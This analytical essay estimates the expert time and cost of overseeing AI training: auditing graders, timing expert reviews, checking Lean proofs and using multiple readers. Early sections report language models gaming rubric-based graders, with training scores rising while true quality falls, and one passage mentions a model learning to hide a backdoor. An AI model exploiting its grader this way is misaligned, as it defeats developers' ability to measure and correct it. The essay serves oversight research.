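Yang and colleagues observed the same pattern over a longer run. Their training grader's score on difficult HealthBench questions kept rising to 72%, while a stronger grader's score peaked at 31% around update 240 and then declined. The model was worse at update 600 than at that peak, even though its training score was higher.

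A better grader is an obvious remedy and costs little compared with experts. The grader Yang and colleagues used for checking cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, 20 times as much as their training grader. At those prices, reading a 100,000-token attempt and writing a 1,000-token assessment would cost about $0.32. Grading all 6.4 million episodes would cost about $2 million, compared with $320 million for experts at $100 an hour.

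A grader that applies a rubric correctly still can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, judges preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics have a milder imbalance, at 76% and 23%.

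These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. The checkers were also models, so they may have missed errors that an expert would catch. A frontier developer may have no stronger model to do the checking, in which case experts would have to find the exploitation themselves.

### The hours that auditing restores

No published study seems to measure how much expert time developers spend auditing and repairing graders, but it is possible to make a rough estimate. For an audit, experts judge a sample of recent outputs and compare their verdicts with the grader's. The hours are

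fields × audits per run × outputs per audit × hours per output.

With 100 fields and half an hour per output, this gives:

| | Audits per run | Outputs per audit in each field | Outputs judged | Hours | Share of 6.4 million episodes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 2 | 50 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Middle | 4 | 100 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 0.6% |
| High | 6 | 300 | 180,000 | 90,000 | 2.8% |

The high case uses the same sample size as Mahmoud and colleagues, who tested 300 prompts per field at each check, and includes one audit for every 100 updates in a 600-update run. If the grader is wrong about 20% of outputs, a sample of 300 measures that rate to within about 5 percentage points and a sample of 50 to within about 11.

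Larger checks are feasible. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians each graded 5,750 responses on up to 30 criteria. At half an hour per response, each group would have spent about 2,900 hours on one field, more than three times the 900 hours per field in the high case. The grading was done to validate a benchmark, which requires more precision than a routine check during training.

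Repairing rubrics adds authoring hours, which H leaves out. If a tenth of the 100,000 rubrics needed half an hour of work each, repairs would take 5,000 hours. The imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found suggests that every rubric might need new penalties for errors and padding, in which case repairs would take 50,000 hours at the same rate. Later runs could reuse the repaired rubrics, but each new model would need a new round of audits.

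Some methods may reduce the need for repairs. Yang and colleagues ignored a random part of each rubric at every update, so that the model could not rely on one easily satisfied criterion. In science, the model then fell 16.4 percentage points from its peak instead of 21.5, so the method mostly delays the problem. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair rubric defects before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no outside grader, which is how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble the ones it gives when it can see the rubric. This resemblance peaked within 100 updates of the peak in true quality, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training or call in experts.

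Expert judgments collected for training can sometimes also serve as audits, which then require no extra hours. A developer that has experts judge a random 1% of episodes throughout the run already has 64,000 verdicts to compare with its grader's, more than the middle case requires. It would need separate audits if it collected all its judgments early, or if it sent experts only the cases its grader scored with low confidence.

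## How long an expert takes to judge one output

Judging 1% of the episodes in a training run of 6.4 million takes 32,000 hours if each judgment takes half an hour. The half hour is a guess and may be too short. Professionals took more than three times as long when OpenAI timed them judging work from their own occupations.

### Times that researchers have measured

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on work from 44 occupations, including spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. An expert in the occupation received the original request, any reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces and justified the ranking in detail. Monitoring software measured an average of 109 minutes the first time an expert graded a given task. At that pace, the 64,000 judgments in the 1% sample would take 116,000 hours, or 58 person-years.

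Professionals took 404 minutes (6.7 hours) on average to do the same tasks, so judging took about 27% as long as doing. This ratio is approximate because software measured the grading time, while the professionals reported their own working times. A separate summary of the same 220 tasks also gives a longer average working time of 9.49 hours, which would lower the ratio to 19%.

Grading probably gets faster once an expert knows the task. Patwardhan and colleagues say that the average comparison took "over an hour", which suggests that repeat gradings took less than 109 minutes. A model makes many attempts at each training task, so developers could save time by having the same expert judge several of them. If the first attempt takes 109 minutes to judge and each later one takes 40, one expert can judge ten attempts in under eight hours, while ten experts judging one attempt each would need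 about 18 hours in total.

Even so, at an hour per comparison, the whole test would have taken about seven person-years of grading. Seven models each produced three outputs per task, and three graders judged each output, for a total of 13,860 comparisons. Graders who ranked several outputs together would have saved some of that time.

Even with all this care, two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, and an automatic grader agreed with the experts on 66%. The requests spelled out the full context, whereas a reviewer of ordinary office work often has to spend extra time finding out what the client wanted.

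Reading a short record of an AI agent's work is much quicker. Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Memento No More*, trained agents to look up answers in databases and to do office work with email, calendars and spreadsheets. They read runs that had failed, worked out what had gone wrong and wrote hints to prevent it. They estimate that each finished hint took 19 minutes:

- 5 minutes to read a failed run and find the mistake,
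- 5 minutes to write and revise the hint, along with instructions for a language model that looked for the same mistake in other runs, and
- 9 minutes to check that both worked.

The readers could work quickly because they were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks, and because a program had already picked out the failures by comparing the agents' answers with the correct ones. The trained agents also wrote only about 500 tokens per task. Erdil and colleagues gave a length of 100,000 tokens for attempts at the newest training tasks in 2025. At five minutes per 500 tokens, one such attempt would take nearly 17 hours to read.

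The software engineering paper *Can Large Language Models Improve SE Active Learning via Warm-Starts?* (Senthilkumar and Menzies, 2025) reports that experts can label 10 to 20 items an hour, or one every three to six minutes, to a standard that a panel of other experts would accept. Some of its examples are slower. One panel spent nine hours on 60 software projects, each described by 20 attributes, or nine minutes per project. If the panel had five members, each project took 45 minutes of expert time. According to another source it cites, an interview covering ten items may take two hours.

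Most of these items were rows of data about software projects and contained nothing written by an AI. The times are therefore better evidence of how fast experts can give a considered opinion on something small than of how long they need to judge a model's work.

### From short tasks to long ones

The longest of these times comes from tasks that take a professional about a day. A much more capable model would do work that takes a person weeks or months, and no study seems to have timed experts judging many outputs of that length. Estimates have to extend the times from shorter tasks, usually with a formula like

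t = a × L^b

where L is the number of hours a person would need to do the task, a is the review time for a one-hour task, and b controls how fast review time grows. If b is 1, a task twice as long takes twice as long to review. If b is 0.5, it takes only 1.4 times as long.

With 15 minutes of review for a one-hour task, the formula gives these review times:

| Time to do the task | b = 0.5 | b = 0.75 | b = 1 |
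|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 8 hours | 42 minutes | 1.2 hours | 2 hours |
| 40 hours | 1.6 hours | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| 160 hours | 3.2 hours | 11 hours | 40 hours |
| 2,000 hours | 11 hours | 75 hours | 500 hours |

Experts would need about 316,000 hours to make 100,000 judgments of 160-hour tasks if b, the exponent relating judging time to task length, is 0.5, and 4 million hours if b is 1. For tasks this long, that difference is larger than any that would come from plausible disagreement about the 15 minutes assumed for judging a one-hour task.

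The result still depends on the starting point. Fitting the formula to GDPval's averages (109 minutes of review for a 404-minute task) gives 43 hours of review for the 160-hour task if b is 1, close to the table's 40. If b is 0.5, it gives 8.9 hours, almost three times the table's 3.2. With b at 0.5, the same fit also implies 42 minutes of review for a one-hour task, so a and b can't be taken from different sources without checking that they are consistent.

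GDPval's published averages give only one point, which isn't enough to determine b. OpenAI's earlier work on book summaries gives a second. Comparing two summaries took about 2.3 minutes, and writing one took about three times as long. Review time was therefore about a third of working time for a seven-minute task and 19% to 27% for a task of seven to nine hours. Fitting a curve through both points gives a b between 0.88 and 0.95. If b is 0.9 and the curve passes through the GDPval point, the 160-hour task would take 31 hours to review.

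This is weak evidence because the two projects used different judges, different kinds of work and different standards of care, and the 160-hour task is far longer than the average task in either. OpenAI could provide better evidence from data it already has, because its software timed the grading and the tasks range from half an hour to 100 hours.

Long tasks may also have a lower b, because reviewers usually judge a finished product, which does not grow in proportion to the work behind it. A consultant might spend a month on a 20-page report that a colleague can read in an hour. But if the conclusion depends on a spreadsheet that took three weeks of that month, an hour's reading will not show whether the spreadsheet is right. Where mistakes come from how distant parts fit together, as in a large program, b could even exceed 1.

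Another weakness of recorded times as evidence for b is that they show how long reviewers spent, not how long a reliable verdict would have taken. Reviewers may skim more of a hundred-hour piece of work than of a shorter one. The data would then show a low b, and a developer who used it to set a budget would get less careful reviews of its most complicated outputs.

These figures suggest the following range for t:

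| | Time per judgment | Hours for 100,000 judgments | Basis |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Low | 5 minutes | 8,300 | Finding the mistake in a short failed run |
| Middle | 2 hours | 200,000 | GDPval's 109 minutes, rounded up |
| High | 40 hours | 4 million | A 160-hour task with b near 1 |

The low and middle values come from measured or estimated times, while the high value is an extrapolation.

### Mathematics that few people can check

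On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or partial results for 372 mathematics problems. Specialists had tried and failed to solve many of these problems, and few people can judge a new proof in any one of the areas involved.

A computer can do much of the checking if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%.

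People still have to check that the code proves what the manuscript says. Xena illustrates this with a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The code looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice the error quickly.

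In OpenAI's release, the mismatch was sometimes larger. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the manuscript's main result. One manuscript's main theorem covers all of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not said that the code covered everything, but a reviewer who checked only that the code ran would still have credited the wrong theorem.

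Once the statement is right, someone has to run the code. That is usually easy, but Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long. Anthropic asked the Xena blogger to look at it, but his computer ran out of memory, and he could not vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

For work like this, the time an expert needs depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on a line or two because a trusted library already defines everything in it. Other theorems need far more reading. The company Axiom has used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry groups. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written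 code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines.

If an expert could check 100 lines of definitions an hour, those two statements would take 56 and 100 hours. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of Axiom's definitions carefully. He considered the proof the best evidence that the definitions were right, presumably because a wrong one would probably have made the theorem false. Checked definitions can also go into a shared library, which saves time on every later theorem that uses them.

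More than half of the manuscripts, about 400, had no Lean code, so people had to read the arguments. If a specialist spent 40 hours on each, the total would be 16,000 hours, or eight person-years. At $100 an hour, each review would cost $4,000. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000, so checking a result would cost at least four times as much as producing it.

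OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts without Lean code a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI traced the problem to a sign error that broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues describe as normal at the frontier of mathematics. These 17 problems were found in four days, so 17 is a minimum for the number of flawed manuscripts.

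Reviewers can stop when they find a fatal mistake, but they have to read a correct proof to the end, so the quick withdrawals do not mean that a proof takes less than a day to judge. Suppose a full reading takes 40 hours and a reviewer finds a fatal mistake after 20 on average. The average judgment then takes 22 hours if 10% of a model's proofs are correct, and 38 hours if 90% are. A better model's outputs can therefore take longer to review on average, even if the problems get no harder.

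Much of this reviewing will never appear in a developer's budget. OpenAI published the manuscripts with a procedure for revising them, described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and mathematicians elsewhere can now read them as unpaid volunteers. But a developer that wanted to train on reviewers' verdicts could not count on volunteers to read thousands of proofs on schedule.

### Help from AI reviewers

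An AI assistant can shorten a review by summarizing the work, pointing to suspicious steps or finding repeats of a known mistake. An estimate can include this by multiplying the expert's time t by a factor g, which is 1 if the assistant saves no time and 0.5 if it halves the time.

In *Memento No More*, a person found a mistake in one run and described it, and a language model then searched the other runs for it. On the database tasks, 32 such descriptions located 167 flawed steps. Finding a mistake, describing it and checking the model's search took about 12 minutes per description, or 6.4 hours in total. Finding each of the 167 steps by reading a separate run for five minutes would have taken a person 13.9 hours. A rough calculation from these figures puts g at about 0.46.

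The assistant was also accurate. In the first round of corrections on these tasks, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of correct runs and missed 0.3% of faulty ones. In the next round, it wrongly flagged 0.1% and missed 0.7%.

But these mistakes were narrow, such as misreading the name of a database column, and a person had already described each one. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much time an assistant would save on a legal brief whose flaws nobody has found yet. Even a low error rate also creates a lot of work in a large run. If the assistant wrongly flagged 0.3% of 6.4 million episodes, it would raise about 19,000 false alarms for each kind of mistake. Dismissing them at five minutes each would take 1,600 hours.

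### When verdicts arrive late

Checking that the 290 Lean statements match their manuscripts would take one person about seven weeks at an hour per statement, which a company could easily spare. Yet more than five weeks after the release, according to Xena, nobody had done the checks systematically. Training can't wait nearly as long for checks as a mathematics archive can.

The time that one round of judgments takes is

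weeks = (N × t × r) / (number of experts × hours each works per week).

Hiring more experts shortens the wait only until each has a single output to judge. Suppose a round has 1,000 outputs, each judged by one expert for 40 hours. At $100 an hour, the judging costs $4 million. A hundred experts working full time would need ten weeks, and a thousand would need one. Two thousand would still need a week, unless experts could split a single judgment.

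Waiting a week for expert verdicts is a long delay in a training run. Suppose the run costs $100 million in computing and makes 600 updates to the model over 30 days, or 20 a day. If the developer pauses the run for that week, the idle chips cost about $23 million, nearly six times what the experts cost. Four such pauses would cost $93 million, almost as much as the run itself. The developer would presumably use the chips for other work during the pauses, but the model would still be four weeks late.

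If training continues during the review, the verdicts arrive 140 updates after the model produced the outputs. If they show that the model had learned to exploit its grader, the developer may have to discard almost a quarter of the run. If judging an output took 109 minutes, as in GDPval, a verdict could arrive within two updates, provided an expert was free to start at once.

Many experts cannot start immediately. Senthilkumar and Menzies found in earlier work that software experts may be available for only a few hours a week, because their employers need them elsewhere, and that they tire quickly when they have to explain their reasoning. An expert who works three hours a week would need more than 13 weeks to complete a 40-hour judgment. Mercor's part-time contractors, who work 10 to 20 hours a week, would need two to four weeks.

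Human work can take longer than training even when each judgment is short. In the two rounds of corrections on the database tasks, Alakuijala and colleagues needed about 10 hours to produce the hints, while training took 3.75 hours. With one person writing the hints, the computers would have been idle most of the time.

A developer can reduce the delay by training on quick verdicts and keeping the slow ones for audits. It would also need to save copies of the model during training, so that it can go back to an earlier version if a week-long audit finds a serious problem.

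## Second readers, disagreement and quality control

When Greenblatt multiplied 1,000 judgments by ten hours to get 10,000 hours, he assumed that one expert reads each output and nobody checks the verdict. Most simple estimates rest on the same unstated assumption that r, the number of readings per judgment, is 1. If two experts read every output separately, the total doubles to 20,000 hours. On Greenblatt's fixed budget of $2 million, adding a second reader would instead mean halving either the time per reading, to five hours, or the number of outputs, to 500.

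Whether that trade is worthwhile depends mostly on how often an expert is wrong and on whether a second expert would make the same mistake.

### What a majority vote adds

Suppose each output is either good or bad, each reader gives the correct verdict with probability p, and readers make their mistakes independently. For an odd number of readers r, the majority is right with probability

q = Σ C(r, i) × p^(r−i) × (1 − p)^i, summed from i = 0 to (r − 1)/2

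where i is the number of readers who are wrong and C(r, i) is the number of ways to pick them. For three readers who are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two in 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%.

| One reader | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

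An accuracy of 80% is plausible for hard professional work. Experts in GDPval agreed 71% of the time, which is about the rate expected from two independent readers who are each right 82% of the time.

The gain per hour shrinks quickly as readers are added. With the middle values for N and t, 100,000 judgments at two hours each, single readings take 200,000 hours and leave 20,000 wrong verdicts. Using three readers adds 400,000 hours and removes 9,600 of those errors, or 42 hours per error removed. Going from three readers to five adds another 400,000 hours but removes only 4,600 more errors, or 87 hours per error.

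Developers can get the accuracy of three readers in fewer hours by using the third only when the first two disagree. If the first two agree, a third can't change the majority. At 80% accuracy, two readers disagree in 32% of cases, so each judgment takes 2.32 readings on average instead of 3. This saves 136,000 hours in the example and gives the same verdicts.

The table also assumes that readers are equally accurate. In *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010) worked out when a group of three does better than its best member. If the three are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, their majority is right 91% of the time, so the developer would get more accurate answers from the best reader alone, in a third of the hours. Voting also lowers accuracy when readers are wrong more often than right. Three readers who are each right 40% of the time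 produce a majority that is right only 35% of the time.

### When readers make the same mistakes

Experts who trained at the same schools may share a blind spot, and a persuasive but false argument can fool several of them. Let ρ be the correlation between two readers' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The number of independent readers that r correlated readers are worth is

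effective readers = r / (1 + (r − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from averaging scores. If each reader's error has variance σ², the average of r independent errors has variance σ²/r. If every pair of errors has a positive correlation ρ, the average has variance σ² × (1 + (r − 1)ρ) / r, the same as fewer independent readers would give.

| Readers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
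| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Five readers with a correlation of 0.5 take five times the hours of one reader but are worth only 1.7 independent readers. At that correlation, hiring more readers can never raise the figure above two.

The formula is only a rough guide for majority votes, but even a small correlation between readers' errors reduces the benefit of voting. Errors are correlated partly because some outputs are harder than others. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) gives the extreme case, in which every reader gets the easy items right and the hard ones wrong, so voting changes nothing. In a milder case, readers are right 95% of the time on half the outputs and 65% on the other half. They average 80%, and ρ is only 0.14, but a majority of three is right 85.6% of the time, compared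 with 89.6% if their errors were independent.

Correlation between readers' errors also makes agreement a poor measure of accuracy. Readers who agreed 71% of the time would each be right about 82% of the time if their errors were independent, but only about 71% of the time if ρ were 0.3. Errors that all experts share are a worse problem, because more readings would not expose them.

### More readings or more outputs

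An expert could read a new output instead of one that has already been read. Ipeirotis and three co-authors, extending a 2008 paper by Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, compared labeling new items with relabeling old ones. They took eight datasets with known answers, randomly flipped some of the labels to imitate careless labelers, and trained decision trees (simple models that classify items by a series of yes-or-no tests) on the altered data.

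Neither relabeling existing examples nor labeling new ones was always better. In a dataset about mushrooms, with 100 examples and labelers who were right 60% of the time, relabeling the same examples improved the model more than adding new ones. With 50 examples and labelers who were right 80% of the time, adding new examples was better, because several readings made the labels nearly perfect but 50 examples were too few to learn from.

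Second readings generally become competitive with labeling new examples once new examples stop helping much. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) describes these diminishing returns in a project to label camera images. Increasing the number of labels from 703 to 1,405 raised the model's accuracy from 61.2% to 65.0%, but increasing it from 7,025 to 14,049 raised accuracy only from 70.2% to 71.0%.

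Whether to read an output more than once also depends on prices. When preparing a new example cost three times as much as labeling it, Ipeirotis and colleagues got better models by labeling each example five times, at least with labelers who were right 60% of the time. In expert oversight, reading an output usually costs more than producing it. A two-hour reading costs $200 at $100 an hour, while a new attempt by the model costs between $0.10 and $7.50 on the estimates by Greenblatt and Mechanize. This favors reading more outputs once each over rereading the same ones. The case for repeat readings is stronger if every new output needs a new task, because a task costs $200 to $2,000, or one to ten times as much as the reading.

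Dorner and Hardt proved a stronger result for tests. Suppose a developer has a fixed number of imperfect labels and wants to know which of two classifiers (models that sort items into two classes) is more accurate. If the number of labels is large enough, using one per item gives the best chance of picking the right classifier. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer and found no convincing exception for small numbers of labels.

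When comparing two classifiers, labeling three times as many items once each distinguishes them better than collecting three labels per item. If one classifier is truly 5 points more accurate and labels are right 80% of the time, its expected lead on the test is 3 points. Taking the majority of three labels per item raises that lead to about 4 points, a 32% improvement. Spreading the same number of labels over three times as many items reduces chance variation instead, which makes the lead √3 times as large relative to that variation, a 73% improvement. Majority voting among three labelers never improves the lead by more than 50%, whatever their accuracy.

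The theorem assumes that labels are right more often than not, that their errors don't favor the worse classifier and that new items cost almost nothing. It also concerns models that have finished training. Label errors in a test partly average out over many items, but a model in training learns from the errors. Dorner and Hardt cite conflicting evidence on whether repeated labels help in training. Sheng and colleagues found that they helped some decision trees when labels were very noisy, whereas Chen, Yu and Bowman found the opposite when they fine-tuned language models on labels with realistic errors.

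In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to exploit a reader's errors just as it exploits a grader's. If only one person reads each output, reading more outputs would then reward the same trick more often, while a second reader who wasn't fooled could expose it.

Dorner and Hardt allow an exception for audits, because an audit estimates how often a grader is wrong and doesn't just rank it against another one. Suppose a grader is wrong on 20% of outputs and the experts checking it are wrong on 10%, independently. The grader and an expert will disagree on 26% of outputs, and a larger sample won't bring that figure down to the grader's actual error rate of 20%. Using the majority verdict of three experts would lower it to about 22%.

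Later studies of human ratings disagree about how to divide a budget:

- *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice.
- In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which predicts how a whole panel would label an item, spreading labels over more items was better at all 15 budgets tested. The second additional label on an item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first.
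- *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) recommends the reverse in some cases. With the total fixed, as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison of two models more reproducible.
- *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's habits raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another, which concerns toxic comments.

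Much of the conflict probably arises because the ratings serve different purposes. People reasonably differ about whether a comment is toxic, so a developer that wants to capture the range of opinion has to ask many of them. But a hundred experts checking whether a contract clause is enforceable would mostly give the same answer.

### Cheap labels and costly labels

A developer can also improve accuracy by giving one expert more time or hiring a better one. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured when this is worth the extra money. They set hypothetical prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for an unreliable one, then trained Llama-3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, first on the unreliable labels and then on the correct ones. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, and a much smaller model supplied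 the unreliable labels.

They found three regimes. Up to $64, the best strategy was to buy only cheap labels, since 64 correct labels were too few to train on. From $256 to just under $1,024, a mixture worked best. From $1,024 upward, the developer could afford enough correct labels, and spending on cheap ones was a waste. The best results on three of the tasks were:

| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
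|---:|---:|---:|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

The shares refer to the number of labels, so cheap labels accounted for a little under half of the spending at the $257 budget. At $1,025 they accounted for only about 4%, which is close to the all-quality strategy. Putting two labeled examples in the prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points without increasing the budget.

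If a careful judgment takes ten hours and a quick one takes one hour, each dollar in these prices stands for ten hours. Quick judgments are then best up to 640 hours, a mixture from 2,560, and only careful judgments from 10,240. Greenblatt's plan to use 10,000 hours for careful judgments alone would be just below that last threshold. He also assumed that the model had already learned from plenty of ordinary feedback, which makes his plan look better than this comparison suggests.

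Larger models seemed to need fewer labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, between 256 and 1,024 correct labels brought out most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge but did not reliably do so for the 8B model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten labels. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o-mini in ways that make the test easy for it. If the pattern holds, it supports Shlegeris's suggestion to collect fewer but more careful judgments, which would mean a higher r or t and a lower N.

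No later study seems to have repeated the comparison with frontier models and expert judges. The nearest evidence concerns reward models. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million unfiltered preference pairs to a small starting set barely improved the model, while adding filtered pairs continued to improve it. People in that project spent between ten seconds and five minutes on a pair, so the result supports quality control for quick judgments but is little evidence about demanding ones.

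### A clinical benchmark with wrong answers

Nobody reread the labels in MedCalc-Bench, a public test in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score, such as the patient's risk of returning to hospital. Its creators used GPT-4 to extract the facts from each note and computer programs to calculate the answer treated as correct. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight* that at least 27% of the 1,047 test answers were probably wrong.

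Their audit had three stages:

1. Five copies of an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each existing answer. At least four of the five objected to 279 answers, or 26.6%.
2. Five copies calculated every answer again without seeing the original. At least four agreed on 887 answers, and 286 of those either differed from the original by more than 5% or said that the notes did not allow a calculation. That is 27.3% of the test.
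3. Three physicians recalculated 50 of these 286 disputed answers, choosing cases in their own specialties. One physician worked on each case without seeing either answer. They agreed with the original answer in 10 cases and with the new one in 37.

Some of the mistakes were obvious. GPT-4 had apparently read a hemoglobin level as an albumin level, giving the patient a level that no living person could have. Another answer applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was dangerously low.

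Physicians did a small share of the work. They did the 50 recalculations, and one of them also checked seven of the AI agent's objections and agreed with them all. If each reading took 15 minutes, which is a guess, the 57 readings would take about 14 hours. At the same rate, having one physician read every answer would take 262 hours, and having three do so would take 785. Ye and colleagues say that covering the rest of the test would have required about ten times as much physician time as they had.

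The five AI agents were copies of one model, and their votes were much less reliable than five independent votes would be. If each copy were right 80% of the time and erred independently, fewer than 1% of the answers backed by at least four copies would be wrong. The physicians disagreed with 13 of 50 such answers (26%). Some of that disagreement may be because those cases were among the most disputed and a single physician can be wrong, but the copies probably also make the same mistakes as each other.

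Some of the remaining disagreements had no correct answer. Many notes covered several visits without saying which one the score was for, and guidelines for converting methadone doses had changed, with one multiplier falling from 12 to 4.7. Additional readers would have disagreed over these questions too. The developer needs an expert to rewrite or remove such questions, which takes authoring hours.

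Ye and colleagues then measured the effect on training. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on the same 4,593 problems, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recalculated ones. On the 887 test problems with recalculated answers, the copy trained on recalculated answers scored 71.4% and the other scored 62.6%. That comparison favors the copy trained on recalculated answers, since the same AI procedure produced its training answers and the test answers. But that copy also led by 13.5 points on the 50 problems that physicians had solved.

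The benefit hardly carried over to other medical tests, where the second copy led by only 0.2 to 1.9 points. Errors in the training answers also had a limited effect, since replacing roughly a quarter of the answers changed accuracy by less than 9 points. Still, a few hours of physicians' time helped confirm a correction that further training on the old answers could not have made.

### Settling disputes and checking the readers

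Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied stricter standards in *OSReward*. They collected 1,019 records of AI agents using computers, with up to 100 steps in a record. Three people separately read every screenshot, thought and action in each record and decided whether the agent had completed its task. If they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the record together and reached a verdict by discussion.

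The whole process took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per record kept. Each record was read at least three times, so a reading took at most 16 minutes on average. The readers had disagreed on most of the 284 hardest records. If the senior reviewers had to settle about 284 records, r was roughly 3.6.

Those disagreements also helped reveal weaknesses in AI graders. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models, and the leading ones looked adequate on the full set of records, but the best was right on less than 70% of the hard ones. A developer could therefore use disagreements among its experts to choose what to audit.

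Disagreement is a less reliable guide to which verdicts need another reading than the estimated probability that the majority is wrong. Ipeirotis and colleagues found that giving extra labels to the examples with the most mixed verdicts did worse in the long run than treating all examples equally. This method kept adding labels to a few examples that would always have mixed verdicts, and never revisited those on which the first labelers had agreed on the wrong answer. Choosing examples by the estimated probability that the majority was wrong, which takes the number of votes into account, worked much better.

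A model can help choose the verdicts to recheck. *ACT as Human* (2025) describes a system in which one model labels data, a model then looks for likely mistakes, and people correct them. Ideally, people would check only as many items as the labeling model gets wrong. Because the search misses some mistakes, the system needed a 10% buffer, which nearly closed the remaining gap in four of six datasets. If the same approach worked on experts who are wrong 20% of the time, an ideal search would bring r to 1.2.

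Developers also have to check whether readers are doing the work, for example by mixing in outputs whose correct verdict is already known. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyzes a scheme that pays readers a bonus for getting these right, because readers who can ask an AI for the answer may otherwise stop making an effort. Relying on AI in this way would do more damage than ordinary carelessness, because if five experts all ask the same chatbot, ρ approaches 1 and the developer is paying five people for what is effectively one opinion.

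These checks also take expert time. Suppose a developer needs 100,000 judgments at two hours each, or 200,000 hours. Adding 4,000 readings of outputs whose correct verdict is known would take 8,000 hours, and having three specialists settle the verdicts on 300 such outputs would take another 1,800. Together, these add about 5% to the original hours. But 300 outputs across 100 fields is only three per field, and experts would soon recognize them. With 30 per field, settling the verdicts would take 18,000 hours.

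### Low, middle and high values

Judging the tone of an email and judging whether code contains a backdoor need separate values of r, because misjudging tone does little harm, but a wrong verdict on the code could teach a model to hide a backdoor. The hours are for 100,000 judgments at two hours per reading.

| | r | Hours | What it pays for |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Routine, low | 1.05 | 210,000 | One reading, plus a few outputs with known verdicts |
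| Routine, middle | 1.25 | 250,000 | The same, plus a second reading of the most doubtful 20% |
| Routine, high | 1.7 | 340,000 | Labels collected per label kept in the camera-image project |
| High-stakes, low | 2.3 | 460,000 | Two readings, and a third if they disagree |
| High-stakes, middle | 3.6 | 720,000 | Three readings, with two senior reviewers for disputes |
| High-stakes, high | 5 | 1,000,000 | Five readings of every output |

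The high-stakes values improve accuracy much less if readers' errors are correlated. In that case, a developer would do better to hire experts with different training than to hire more of the same kind. The value for the camera images comes from labels that took about eight seconds each, so it may be too generous for two-hour readings.

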